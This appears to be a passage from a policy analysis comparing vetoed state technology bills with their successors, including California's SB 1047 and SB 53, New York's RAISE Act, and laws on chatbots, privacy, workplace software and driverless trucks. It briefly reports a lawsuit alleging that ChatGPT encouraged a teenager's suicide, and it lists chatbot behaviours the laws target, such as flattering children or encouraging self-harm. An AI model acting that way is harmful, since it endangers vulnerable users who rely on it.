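Newsom's objections to SB 1047 do not explain well what SB 53 left out. SB 53 did not address his main complaint, that SB 1047 covered models based on their size. Fortune (2024) understood him to want a future bill that dealt only with AI used in high-risk settings, in critical decisions or with sensitive data, and SB 53 is not limited in that way either. None of his objections explains why SB 53 has no Board of Frontier Models, no duties on computing providers and no power for the attorney general to claim damages.

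Wiener could reasonably say that the veto message gave him little to work with. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he complained that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. His complaint fits the bargaining model, in which vetoes come from uncertainty, although a senator whose bill has just failed also has a reason to say that nobody warned him.

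Veto messages may be poor guides in general. In the model of veto threats that Cameron and McCarty describe, a president who would sign whatever Congress wants can say so and be believed. All other presidents make the same threat, because sounding tougher brings a better offer. Legislators learn from the threat that they must concede something, but not how much.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, presented a less charitable explanation from anonymous supporters of SB 1047. Alexander thought Newsom's objection that the bill covered only large models was a pretext, because no interested group wanted it to cover smaller ones. He also pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and who "apparently" lobbied against the bill. This is one side's account, and it contains no direct evidence that a donor changed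 Newsom's mind. Still, a year later Newsom signed a law that did not address his main objection to SB 1047, so that objection was probably not the reason for his veto.

The audit requirement is the best test of whether policy learning explains why provisions drop out. Newsom's own expert group had recommended outside assessment, and Wiener's July text had addressed the obvious practical worry, a shortage of competent auditors, by starting the audits in 2030. When the September amendments removed the audits, committee staff pointed to opponents' concerns and cited no finding that audits fail.

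The expert group recommended the outside checks that the final law lacks. Fortune noted that Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose to help lead the group, had opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up that had raised $230 million. Her group's support for outside checks also makes it harder to argue that Newsom simply handed the subject to the industry.

Wiener's spokesperson, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes to SB 53 came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". The governor's office and industry were negotiating over the same text at the same time, and the public record does not show which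 of them wanted the audits removed.

Only one change is easy to trace, and it made the bill stricter. The July text set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths or injuries, a figure Mebust explained by saying, "We had to pick a number." Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot", and the September amendments cut it to 50.

### What the companies wanted

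Most of the companies' public letters about SB 1047 attacked the whole bill. Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development", and the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders warned that its "vague language" could "kill California tech", as Local News Matters reported. OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support open-source AI, wrote that the definitions were vague and the compute thresholds would soon be outdated, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

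Anthropic made more specific requests, and its letters are the clearest evidence linking a company's request to a changed provision. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic asked Wiener to stop the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Wiener made the change in August 2024, and Brookings judged it the most significant amendment to the bill. He did not accept all of Anthropic's suggestions, but the company then told Newsom that the amended bill would probably be a "feasible compliance burden".

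The lobbying disclosures show who lobbied, but not whether the lobbying had any influence. Opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis, Pluribus News reported. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did. However, members do not always agree with their trade group.

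Tech Policy Press found that four industry groups together reported just under $500,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. That total covers all their lobbying, which spanned many bills, so nobody can tell how much of it concerned SB 53. It also stops at the end of June, two months before amendments removed the audits.

The order in which provisions disappeared suggests that their cost to developers mattered. The liability provisions, which could have cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, were already missing when Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025. The audits and the $10 million maximum penalty lasted until September. The duty to publish a safety plan, which the leading developers were already doing voluntarily, survived. SB 53 also restored penalties for violations that harm nobody, but capped them at $1 million. Anthropic had wanted the power to impose such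 penalties removed from SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53.

Model size is the most useful case because it is where Newsom's stated view conflicted with the companies' interests. Start-ups and their investors had campaigned hard against rules that might apply to them. SB 53's revenue test gave them what they would have wanted, which was the opposite of what Newsom had written.

Some deletions fit the pressure explanation less well. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably switch it off easily, yet SB 53 does not require it to disclose whether it can. The Markup (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about SB 1047's whistleblower rules in their long letters, but late amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors. SB 53 also kept the duty to explain redactions, which the California Chamber of Commerce had disliked. The Chamber and other trade groups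 stayed opposed after the September cuts, so if Wiener made the cuts to satisfy them, he failed. He more likely made them to satisfy Newsom, which he later described as his aim.

The evidence therefore suggests that bargaining made SB 53 so much weaker, and that companies' costs are the best single predictor of which provisions Wiener dropped. Evidence about what works seems to have mattered more for the provisions he added, such as the reports on new models and on internal risks, than for those he removed.

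### Deletions based on mistakes

Legislators can also drop a provision because people have misdescribed it. Brookings examined four disputed claims about SB 1047 and found that some of them had probably influenced its amendments.

Some critics claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such certainty "virtually impossible". The bill at that time required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Wiener still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" that August.

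Another claim was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. The bill required them to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but in California a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false. Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway. Brookings thought the change might not make much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury.

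Critics had a stronger argument against the shutdown duty. Li wrote that it would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. An amendment in June 2024 had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but another phrase still seemed to cover any large model. The August amendments corrected the wording. Critics were wrong that the bill would directly regulate small start-ups and academics, unless those groups spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model.

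At least one amendment in 2024 was a repair to the bill's design rather than a concession to a campaign. Under the May 16 version, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much another company altered it. After critics found this gap, Wiener closed it with the fine-tuning threshold. This is policy learning in Peter May's sense, and it did not require experience of the law in operation because the fault was visible in the text.

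### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is a good second test because Governor Hochul disclosed her preferred text instead of vetoing the bill. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. In December, Hochul sent back a draft that replaced their text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators took this as a final offer, and a veto seemed likely because their leaders would not accept a straight copy, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

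| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first offer | Agreed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue, as in SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million, reportedly | $1 million |
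| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million, reportedly | $3 million |

Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the agreement as "certain clarifications". But the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

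The bargaining model explains why Hochul's first offer was so low if we change who writes the text. In California the legislature writes the bill and the governor accepts or rejects it, so a governor who wants 3 ends up with 6. In New York the governor can write the text herself, so a governor who wants 3 proposes 3. Legislators who want 8 accept, because 3 is better than the 0 they would get after a veto. Legislators in Albany got somewhat more than that, presumably because a veto would have embarrassed Hochul too.

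Lawmakers recovered the 72-hour deadline and obtained a higher penalty for repeat violations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that safety plans must explain in detail how a company "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them. New York will also have a rule-making office in its Department of Financial Services. The largest developers must fund that office and file ownership statements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither the earlier versions nor California's law included the payment.

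The recovered deadline does less than it appears to, because fewer events now count as incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text passed in June, required a company to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if there was demonstrable evidence that it raised the risk of critical harm. The agreed version uses SB 53's definition, under which a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. It also drops the attorney general's power to seek an injunction for any violation of the act's safety duties, and officials' right to read safety plans almost unredacted.

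Hochul could not have based her rewrite on experience with SB 53, which had been law for little more than two months and had not yet taken effect. The reasonable argument for copying it was that companies would face one set of rules instead of two. Some supporters still objected to turning a law they regarded as a minimum into a maximum. One told Transformer, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that SB 53 would "suddenly become the ceiling".

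The companies' interests again match the result fairly well. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the first offer removed key provisions that the technology industry opposed. The provisions that legislators won back cost firms little, while the release ban and the large penalties stayed out. Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying in New York on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for Hochul, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine that criticised her changes.

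New York's bill lost provisions before it reached Hochul. Bores originally proposed four duties: have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, protect employees who report risks, and disclose serious incidents. MultiState reports that amendments in the legislature removed the audits and the whistleblower protections. Bores explained that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. MultiState gives no reason for dropping the audits. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that Bores had shown the leading companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some responded in detail. Because the audits were removed before the bill passed in June, comparing only the June text with the final law won't show that change.

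## Privacy, chatbot and workplace bills that became law on a later attempt

The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed left out most of SB 1047's duties, but successors to vetoed bills are not always cut back that much. In 2025 and 2026, governors signed successors to four other vetoed technology bills, which covered browser privacy, children's use of online services, chatbots and software that manages workers. All four successors still require companies to do more than publish documents.

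### A privacy setting for browsers

Californians have a legal right to stop businesses from selling their personal information or sharing it with advertisers, but few people use it everywhere they could because they have to ask each business separately. An opt-out preference signal sends the request automatically to every website a person visits. AB 3048, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to offer a setting that sends this signal. The setting would also have let people tell businesses to limit their use of sensitive information, such as health data.

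Newsom vetoed AB 3048 in September 2024. His message, printed in the California State Assembly's journal, objected only to placing a mandate on makers of operating systems "at this time", because no major mobile system had the option the bill required and he thought developers should tackle the design questions before regulators did. He noted that most browsers already had the option or could get it through a plug-in. CalChamber's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), from a business coalition, had asked for a veto on broader grounds, arguing that browsers and operating systems already competed to offer privacy controls. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes landmark bill for privacy rights* disputed Newsom's reason and blamed industry lobbying.

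Lowenthal tried again in 2025 with AB 566. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which helps enforce the state's privacy law, sponsored the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "virtually identical" to the vetoed one. The April version, in LegiPlex's *Assembly Bill No. 566* (2025), still covered smartphones and tablets. By June the bill applied only to browsers and the engines inside them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025). In October, Newsom signed a version limited to browsers.

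Newsom's objection therefore explains the main deletion almost exactly, which is rare among the bills compared here, but it does not explain a smaller one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 566* (2025), defines the signal as a request to opt out of the sale and sharing of personal information, and omits limits on the use of sensitive information. That part was already missing from the April version, although Newsom had not objected to it.

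Dropping operating systems from the bill matters because a browser's signal does not reach other apps. If a weather app sells its users' locations, a setting in the phone's browser will not stop it, and the user still has to find that app's opt-out. The browser requirement is still useful because Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari, the two most popular browsers, had no built-in signal when Newsom vetoed AB 3048, and few people install a plug-in to get one. From January 2027, both must offer a setting that an ordinary person can easily find. AB 566 does not make browser companies liable for websites that ignore the signal, so the law's value depends on the state catching those websites.

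### Vermont keeps half of a bill

Vermont's H.121 combined a general consumer privacy law with a children's design code, which requires online services to consider minors' wellbeing when they design their products and use minors' data. States usually pass these laws separately.

Vermont Governor Phil Scott vetoed H.121 in June 2024. Scott (2024) objected that its private right of action would make the state "a national outlier" and more hostile to business than any other state. He also wanted to wait for the courts to rule on California's children's code, which a judge had blocked as a likely violation of the First Amendment, and he thought the bill's complexity would burden small and mid-sized businesses. He suggested copying Connecticut's privacy law, as New Hampshire largely had.

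The right to sue was already a compromise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Peak Privacy* explains that the House had wanted a broad right and the Senate had removed it from an earlier draft. Under the final text, consumers could sue only data brokers and companies that handled the data of more than 100,000 Vermonters, about one resident in six. They could sue only over sensitive or health data, and only from 2027 until the start of 2029, according to The National Law Review. Scott acknowledged that the provision was narrow, but said it would still hurt mid-sized employers and was frightening small ones.

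Attorney General Charity Clark wondered whether Scott was responding to an earlier version of the bill. In VermontBiz's *AG Clark urges override of governor's Veto of H.121, data privacy act*, she pointed out that the final bill allowed suits only for actual damages and that Vermonters had been able to sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act since 1967. In her office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024), she also complained that Scott's administration had been "almost entirely absent" from years of work on the bill. FastDemocracy's *H 121* records that the House voted to override the veto but the Senate upheld it.

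In 2025 legislators passed the children's code on its own as S.69, and Scott signed it that June, with an effective date of January 2027. National Law Review's *Vermont Enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code* describes a "minimum duty of care", which requires a company to make sure that its design choices and its use of minors' data do not cause foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use, among other harms. The attorney general must also write rules on age checks and prohibited design practices.

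Splitting the bill preserved the duty of care and a right to sue, though a different one. A breach of the children's code counts as an unfair practice under the Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and affected consumers can bring claims, according to *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (S.69)*, an analysis by the Vermont law firm DRM. Unlike the right to sue in H.121, this one is not limited to claims against data brokers and very large data holders. Scott may have objected to it less because it relies on an old statute and applies to online services that minors use, rather than to many kinds of local employers.

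Adults lost more than children when legislators split H.121 and passed its protections for children as S.69. H.121 would have let adults sue a data broker that sold their health data without permission, a right S.69 does not include. Splitting a bill also makes the privacy rules easier to veto, because a governor who dislikes them no longer has to reject popular protections for children at the same time. Supporters then have to win votes for the privacy rules alone.

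Scott's letter had recommended a privacy law and urged patience over the children's code, but the legislature sent him the children's code. By then he had part of the court ruling he wanted to wait for. In August 2024 an appeals court blocked California's reporting requirement and told the lower court to reconsider the rest of the code. California repealed its code in September 2026 and replaced it with a stricter one, WilmerHale reported. As of mid-July 2026 nobody had challenged Vermont's code in court, according to Ungovr's *Vermont* (2026).

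### Children's chatbots: from a ban to a duty

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain something like a human relationship with its user over many conversations. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT can also count as companion chatbots. About half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% use them every day, according to figures in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

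Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations, offering therapy without professional supervision, and flattering children at the expense of accuracy or their safety. Both the attorney general and individuals could have sued, according to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025).

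Newsom vetoed AB 1064 that October. In the message reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he called the behaviour it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that such broad restrictions could lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He had just signed SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and remind minors that they are talking to a machine. He promised to work with legislators on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

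His objection was reasonable. A chatbot composes its answers as it goes, so a company can make harmful answers rare but can seldom show that the system is incapable of giving one. A coalition of opponents pointed out that a chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child without knowing that the child had an eating disorder. They also asked how a company should apply the accuracy rule when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, instead blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

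SB 1119, the law that followed the veto of AB 1064, has more than one predecessor. Padilla was its lead author, and it amends his SB 243. Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks were joint authors, and they also carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, whose authorship was closer to that of AB 1064. Between the veto and these bills, Common Sense Media and OpenAI together proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child safety groups and others objected that the matter belonged in the Legislature. Committee staff wrote that both bills sought to build on the measure's framework.

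*A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, traces SB 1119's rules on harmful outputs to AB 1064. SB 1119 counts here as a successor to AB 1064 because much of the same coalition took up the same purpose, but AB 1064 is not its only source.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces AB 1064's ban with a duty to take "reasonable measures". A company that lets children use its chatbot must try to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest and urging a child to hide usage from parents. The company has not necessarily broken the law if the chatbot gives a harmful answer despite sensible precautions. Wiener had softened SB 1047's duty in a similar way, but SB 53 dropped that duty.

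SB 1119 also sets rules that leave little to a company's judgement. By default, a child can use a chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Also by default, the child receives no push notifications and the chatbot does not draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and act to reduce them.

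Companies must also hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before launch if the product comes out later, and audits must be repeated every two years. A company also needs an audit before it releases a major change that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. It must send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. The Legislature wrote two versions of the audit section. Newsom signed AB 1405, the auditor registry law, so the version that leaves the rules on auditors' independence to the registry applies.

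Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This exemption covers companies like Character.AI, a companion chatbot company with far lower revenue that has already faced serious allegations in lawsuits from several families.

Under SB 1119, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million, 50 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages if the company broke certain rules, including those on crisis response, default settings and harmful outputs. They cannot sue over a skipped risk assessment or audit. WilmerHale noted that SB 1119 was the only one of the AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session to give individuals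 a new right to sue.

The June 2026 version of SB 1119 required annual audits, sent every full audit report to the attorney general, gave researchers access to anonymised audit data and allowed punitive damages. A coalition led by CalChamber called it overly prescriptive, and the final law has none of those four provisions, though it still requires more than disclosure.

SB 1119 may also leave minors with less protection for six months, unless another law covers them. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion should take effect in January 2027, but the replacement duties start in July. The protocol for suicidal users stays in force throughout.

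Still, SB 1119 kept far more than SB 53 did. Newsom had objected to AB 1064's ban, not to controlling what chatbots do with children, and he had promised in writing to help produce another bill, so vetoing a moderate version would have been awkward. The ballot measure also showed that the best-known chatbot company would accept some detailed rules, which made it harder for the industry to argue that such rules were unworkable. Companies had also started to change their products. By the July committee hearing, Character.AI had announced a ban on under-18s, and OpenAI and Meta had announced or introduced parental controls.

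Legislators also had victims in mind. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him, and they publicly supported the bill. Attorneys general from 42 states had written to chatbot companies about similar cases. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, much wider support than SB 1047 had.

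### Workplace software: the duties stay and the notices go

Employers increasingly use software to rank workers, assign their tasks and flag them for discipline. SB 7, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have limited this in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) barred employers from relying solely on such software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they relied on it primarily, a person had to review its output along with other relevant information. Employers could not use customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers. They also had to warn workers 30 days before introducing a system, keep a list of the systems in use, and tell job applicants if software would help decide whom to hire.

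Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the limit on customer ratings would remove a useful way to reward good workers. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips adds in *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* that he saw an overlap with new rules from the state's privacy agency. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

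McNerney's successor bill, SB 947, was initially stricter than SB 7 in several ways. The March 2026 version, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), kept the limit on customer ratings and, unlike SB 7, let workers sue for damages. It also banned software that predicts workers' behaviour and restricted the use of personal data to set individual pay. By June the bill no longer included the customer ratings limit or the right to sue. Business groups still complained that it undid many amendments McNerney had accepted to SB 7. The version Newsom signed on September 30 also lacked the pay restriction and most of the ban on prediction.

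Under the bargaining model, a bill's author can gain by asking for more at first, because later concessions then look larger. It is hard to tell whether McNerney planned this, since the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and may simply have wanted those provisions.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), still forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone solely because of software. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the decision, and cannot use the output if that person finds it inaccurate or cannot confirm it. SB 7 required a review but had no explicit rule for what should happen if the software was wrong. Under SB 947, once the state shows that software played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must also prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law.

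Unlike SB 53, SB 947 kept the duty to check a decision and dropped the advance notices, the list of systems and the notice to job applicants. An employee receives a notice only after the employer has used the software to make a decision, and can then ask for a description of the data. This follows Newsom's objection closely but makes the duty harder to enforce, because the employer sends the notice only if it accepts that it relied primarily on software. If a manager says that the software merely helped, the employee may never find out that there was anything to challenge.

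The check also became weaker. The June version required an "independent investigation", but the final text lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. The Assembly committee described a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A manager would see the mistake by watching the video, but might confirm it after looking only at the log of braking incidents.

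Contractors lost the most protection between SB 7 and SB 947. SB 7 explicitly covered independent contractors and "deactivation", the usual word for removing a driver from an app. SB 947 refers to employees and protects them against discipline and termination, so it probably leaves out most app-based drivers, whom California law generally treats as contractors. Newsom had not objected to covering contractors. Uber and Lyft both opposed SB 947 in June, when it still covered contractors.

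SB 947 keeps SB 7's penalty of $500 per violation. If a manager's review costs $150 of working time, an employer that cares only about money would skip it when the chance of paying the penalty is below 30%. The deterrent may be larger because courts can add punitive damages and legal fees in cases the state brings, but the state must first find the violation. A worker cannot sue under the bill without the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor.

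### The four pairs compared

The table sets out what each governor objected to, what disappeared, and how each successor answers the five questions.

| | Browser signals | Vermont children's code | Children's chatbots | Workplace software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoed bill and successor | AB 3048, AB 566 | H.121, S.69 | AB 1064, SB 1119 | SB 7, SB 947 |
| Main objection | Mandate on mobile operating systems | Right to sue, legal risk and complexity | In effect, a ban for minors | Notices for harmless tools; limit on customer ratings |
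| Main losses | Operating systems; limits on sensitive data | The general privacy law | The ban | Advance notices; ratings limit; contractors |
| Duty | Offer an opt-out setting | Avoid foreseeable harm to minors | Assess risks, take reasonable measures, use safe defaults | Have a person corroborate decisions |
| Information | Public explanation of the signal | Published policies | Published safety policy and audit summary | Notice to the employee afterwards |
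| Independent check | None | None | Audit every two years | None outside the employer |
| Power to stop | State can order compliance | State can seek a court order | Attorney general can seek a court order | Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief |
| Consequence | State penalties | Suits by the state or consumers | Penalties per child; damages for families | $500 per violation |
| Organised backer | State privacy agency | Attorney general, for H.121 | Children's groups and bereaved parents | Union federation |
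| Visible victims | None | None prominent | Named teenagers | Few |

In all three California pairs, Newsom objected to something specific, the author removed or softened it, and the bill's central duty survived. His message on SB 1047 was much vaguer, and SB 53 dropped that bill's central duty. Even a specific objection gives limited protection, though, because the later bills also dropped the sensitive data setting and the coverage of contractors, which he had not complained about. Both would have cost companies money.

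SB 1047 also had several organised sponsors, so having one does not set these bills apart. The sponsors may still differ in strength, since a union federation can keep pressing a Democratic governor over many years and bills, which a small AI safety group cannot easily do.

Public alarm and visible victims are associated more with stronger enforcement than with whether a duty survives. The browser and workplace duties survived with little public alarm and few visible victims, but neither law requires an outside audit or lets individuals sue. SB 1119, which had the most public alarm and visible victims, requires an audit and lets individuals sue. The Vermont code also lets individuals sue, despite having no prominent victims, but that right came from a statute nearly sixty years old, so legislators did not have to win it again.

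These four cases can suggest this pattern but cannot prove it. All four later bills became law, so they cannot show whether bills that failed again, such as those on driverless trucks, lacked the same features. Newsom signed three of the four, and another governor might respond to different things. The features also overlap, since grieving parents attract sponsors, reporters and votes.

Supporters of disclosure first could offer another explanation, that duties survive where legislators already know what to require. That fits the browser law, because the technology existed and worked. It fits SB 1119 less well, because legislators limited a child's conversation to one hour even though companion chatbots were nearly as new as frontier models.

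## Driverless trucks and algorithmic discrimination: bills that failed again or changed

All four successors on browser privacy, children's services, chatbots and workplace software became law, but successful bills alone can't show whether narrowing a bill makes it more likely to be signed. Suppose governors veto 50 bills. Legislators reintroduce 40 of them in narrower form, and ten of those become law. They reintroduce the other ten unchanged, and four of those become law. Someone who studied only the 14 laws would see that ten were narrower than the originals and might conclude that narrowing works, although the unchanged bills did better (40% against 25%).

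California legislators tried three times to require a person aboard driverless vehicles and failed each time. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, which is software treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex or age. Veto threats stopped similar legislation in Connecticut. Colorado passed a law on the subject but rewrote it before it took effect.

Of the 1,102 AI bills MultiState tracked in 2025, only a dozen, in nine states, were safety bills like SB 53. Another 33 were broad consumer-protection bills like Colorado's, and 320 dealt with deepfakes. MultiState had expected the consumer-protection bills to dominate the year, but they made little progress. Two of the safety bills, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law.

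### Three attempts to keep a person aboard

In 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let companies run driverless cars but banned autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. In January of that year, the DMV held a workshop on lifting the ban. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry's AB 316 (unrelated to the 2025 liability law with the same number) would have set conditions if the DMV lifted the ban.

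The bill text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2023) would have required a trained human safety operator in every heavy autonomous vehicle. Manufacturers would have had to report crashes within ten days and, every year, each "disengagement", when the automated system switched off or a person took over for safety. By 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, the DMV would have reported to the Legislature on whether to keep the operator requirement. The DMV could not have allowed driverless operation until a year after a legislative hearing on its report, and then only with the approval of both the Legislature and the governor.

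The Assembly passed AB 316 by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. The Teamsters union sponsored the bill, and technology companies, chambers of commerce and the governor's own business office opposed it. The office's director, Dee Dee Myers, told senators that the bill took "an inflexible approach to regulating a growing industry", according to Land Line's *California Senate advances autonomous trucks restriction*.

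In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (September 2023), Newsom called the bill "unnecessary" because a 2012 law already gave the DMV authority over autonomous vehicles. He promised draft rules for heavy vehicles "in the coming months" and told his labour agency to study the effect on jobs.

Aguiar-Curry sent Newsom almost the same bill in 2024. AB 2286 moved the DMV's report from 2029 to 2030 and kept the operator requirement, the reporting duties and the Legislature's say over driverless permits. The Assembly passed it 70 to 1, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. Newsom vetoed it in a message printed in the California State Assembly's journal, calling it "nearly identical" to the first. He wrote that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of heavy autonomous vehicles, that the DMV had published its draft rules, and that the bill's backers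 had not accepted his office's "multiple rounds of suggested amendments".

AB 33, Aguiar-Curry's 2025 bill, was substantially redesigned. It dropped the general rule for heavy vehicles and required a human operator only for deliveries of goods to homes and businesses, whatever the vehicle's weight. A truck hauling containers from a port to a warehouse would probably not have been covered. An early version exempted food for immediate consumption, according to Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles*.

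The narrower bill, AB 33, received 57 votes in the Assembly, 13 fewer than AB 2286. It then passed two Senate committees, but on September 9, 2025, Senator Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. LegiScan's *CA AB33* lists the move but includes no reason for it. Because AB 33 never reached Newsom, nobody knows whether he would have signed it.

| | AB 316 and AB 2286 | AB 33 | DMV rules of 2026 |
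|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Over 10,000 pounds | Those delivering goods to homes and businesses | All autonomous vehicles, with more test miles for heavy ones |
| Person aboard | Always | Always, for those deliveries | In the first phase of testing |
| Who could remove that person | Legislature and governor | Legislature | DMV |
| Evidence | Crash and disengagement reports; DMV review | DMV evaluation, if funded | Company's safety case and a million test miles |
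| Outcome | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 | Never reached the governor | In force |

### A governor with his own regulator

In the bargaining model, current law stays in place after a governor's veto until the legislature acts again. Newsom, however, could change the rules on trucks through the DMV, whose director he had appointed.

Suppose again that strictness runs from 0 to 10. The DMV's ban on heavy autonomous vehicles is at 10, a permanent requirement for a human operator is at 8, and the governor wants 3. If only the Legislature could change the law, he would sign a bill at 8, because it is closer to 3 than the ban is. But if the DMV, which he controls, can move the rules to 3, he has no reason to sign anything stricter. In that case, he would still have vetoed Aguiar-Curry's bill if she had weakened it to 6 or 5.

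The governor's claim that a regulator was already acting made most kinds of redesign pointless. AB 33 narrowed the list of deliveries that needed an operator, but Newsom had objected that the DMV should decide when trucks no longer needed one. A bill that left that decision to the DMV might have passed, and it could still have included things that regulations cannot easily provide, such as money to retrain drivers or reporting duties that a later governor could not repeal alone. Newsom offered amendments, which suggests there was some room for a deal, but he did not specify them in his message.

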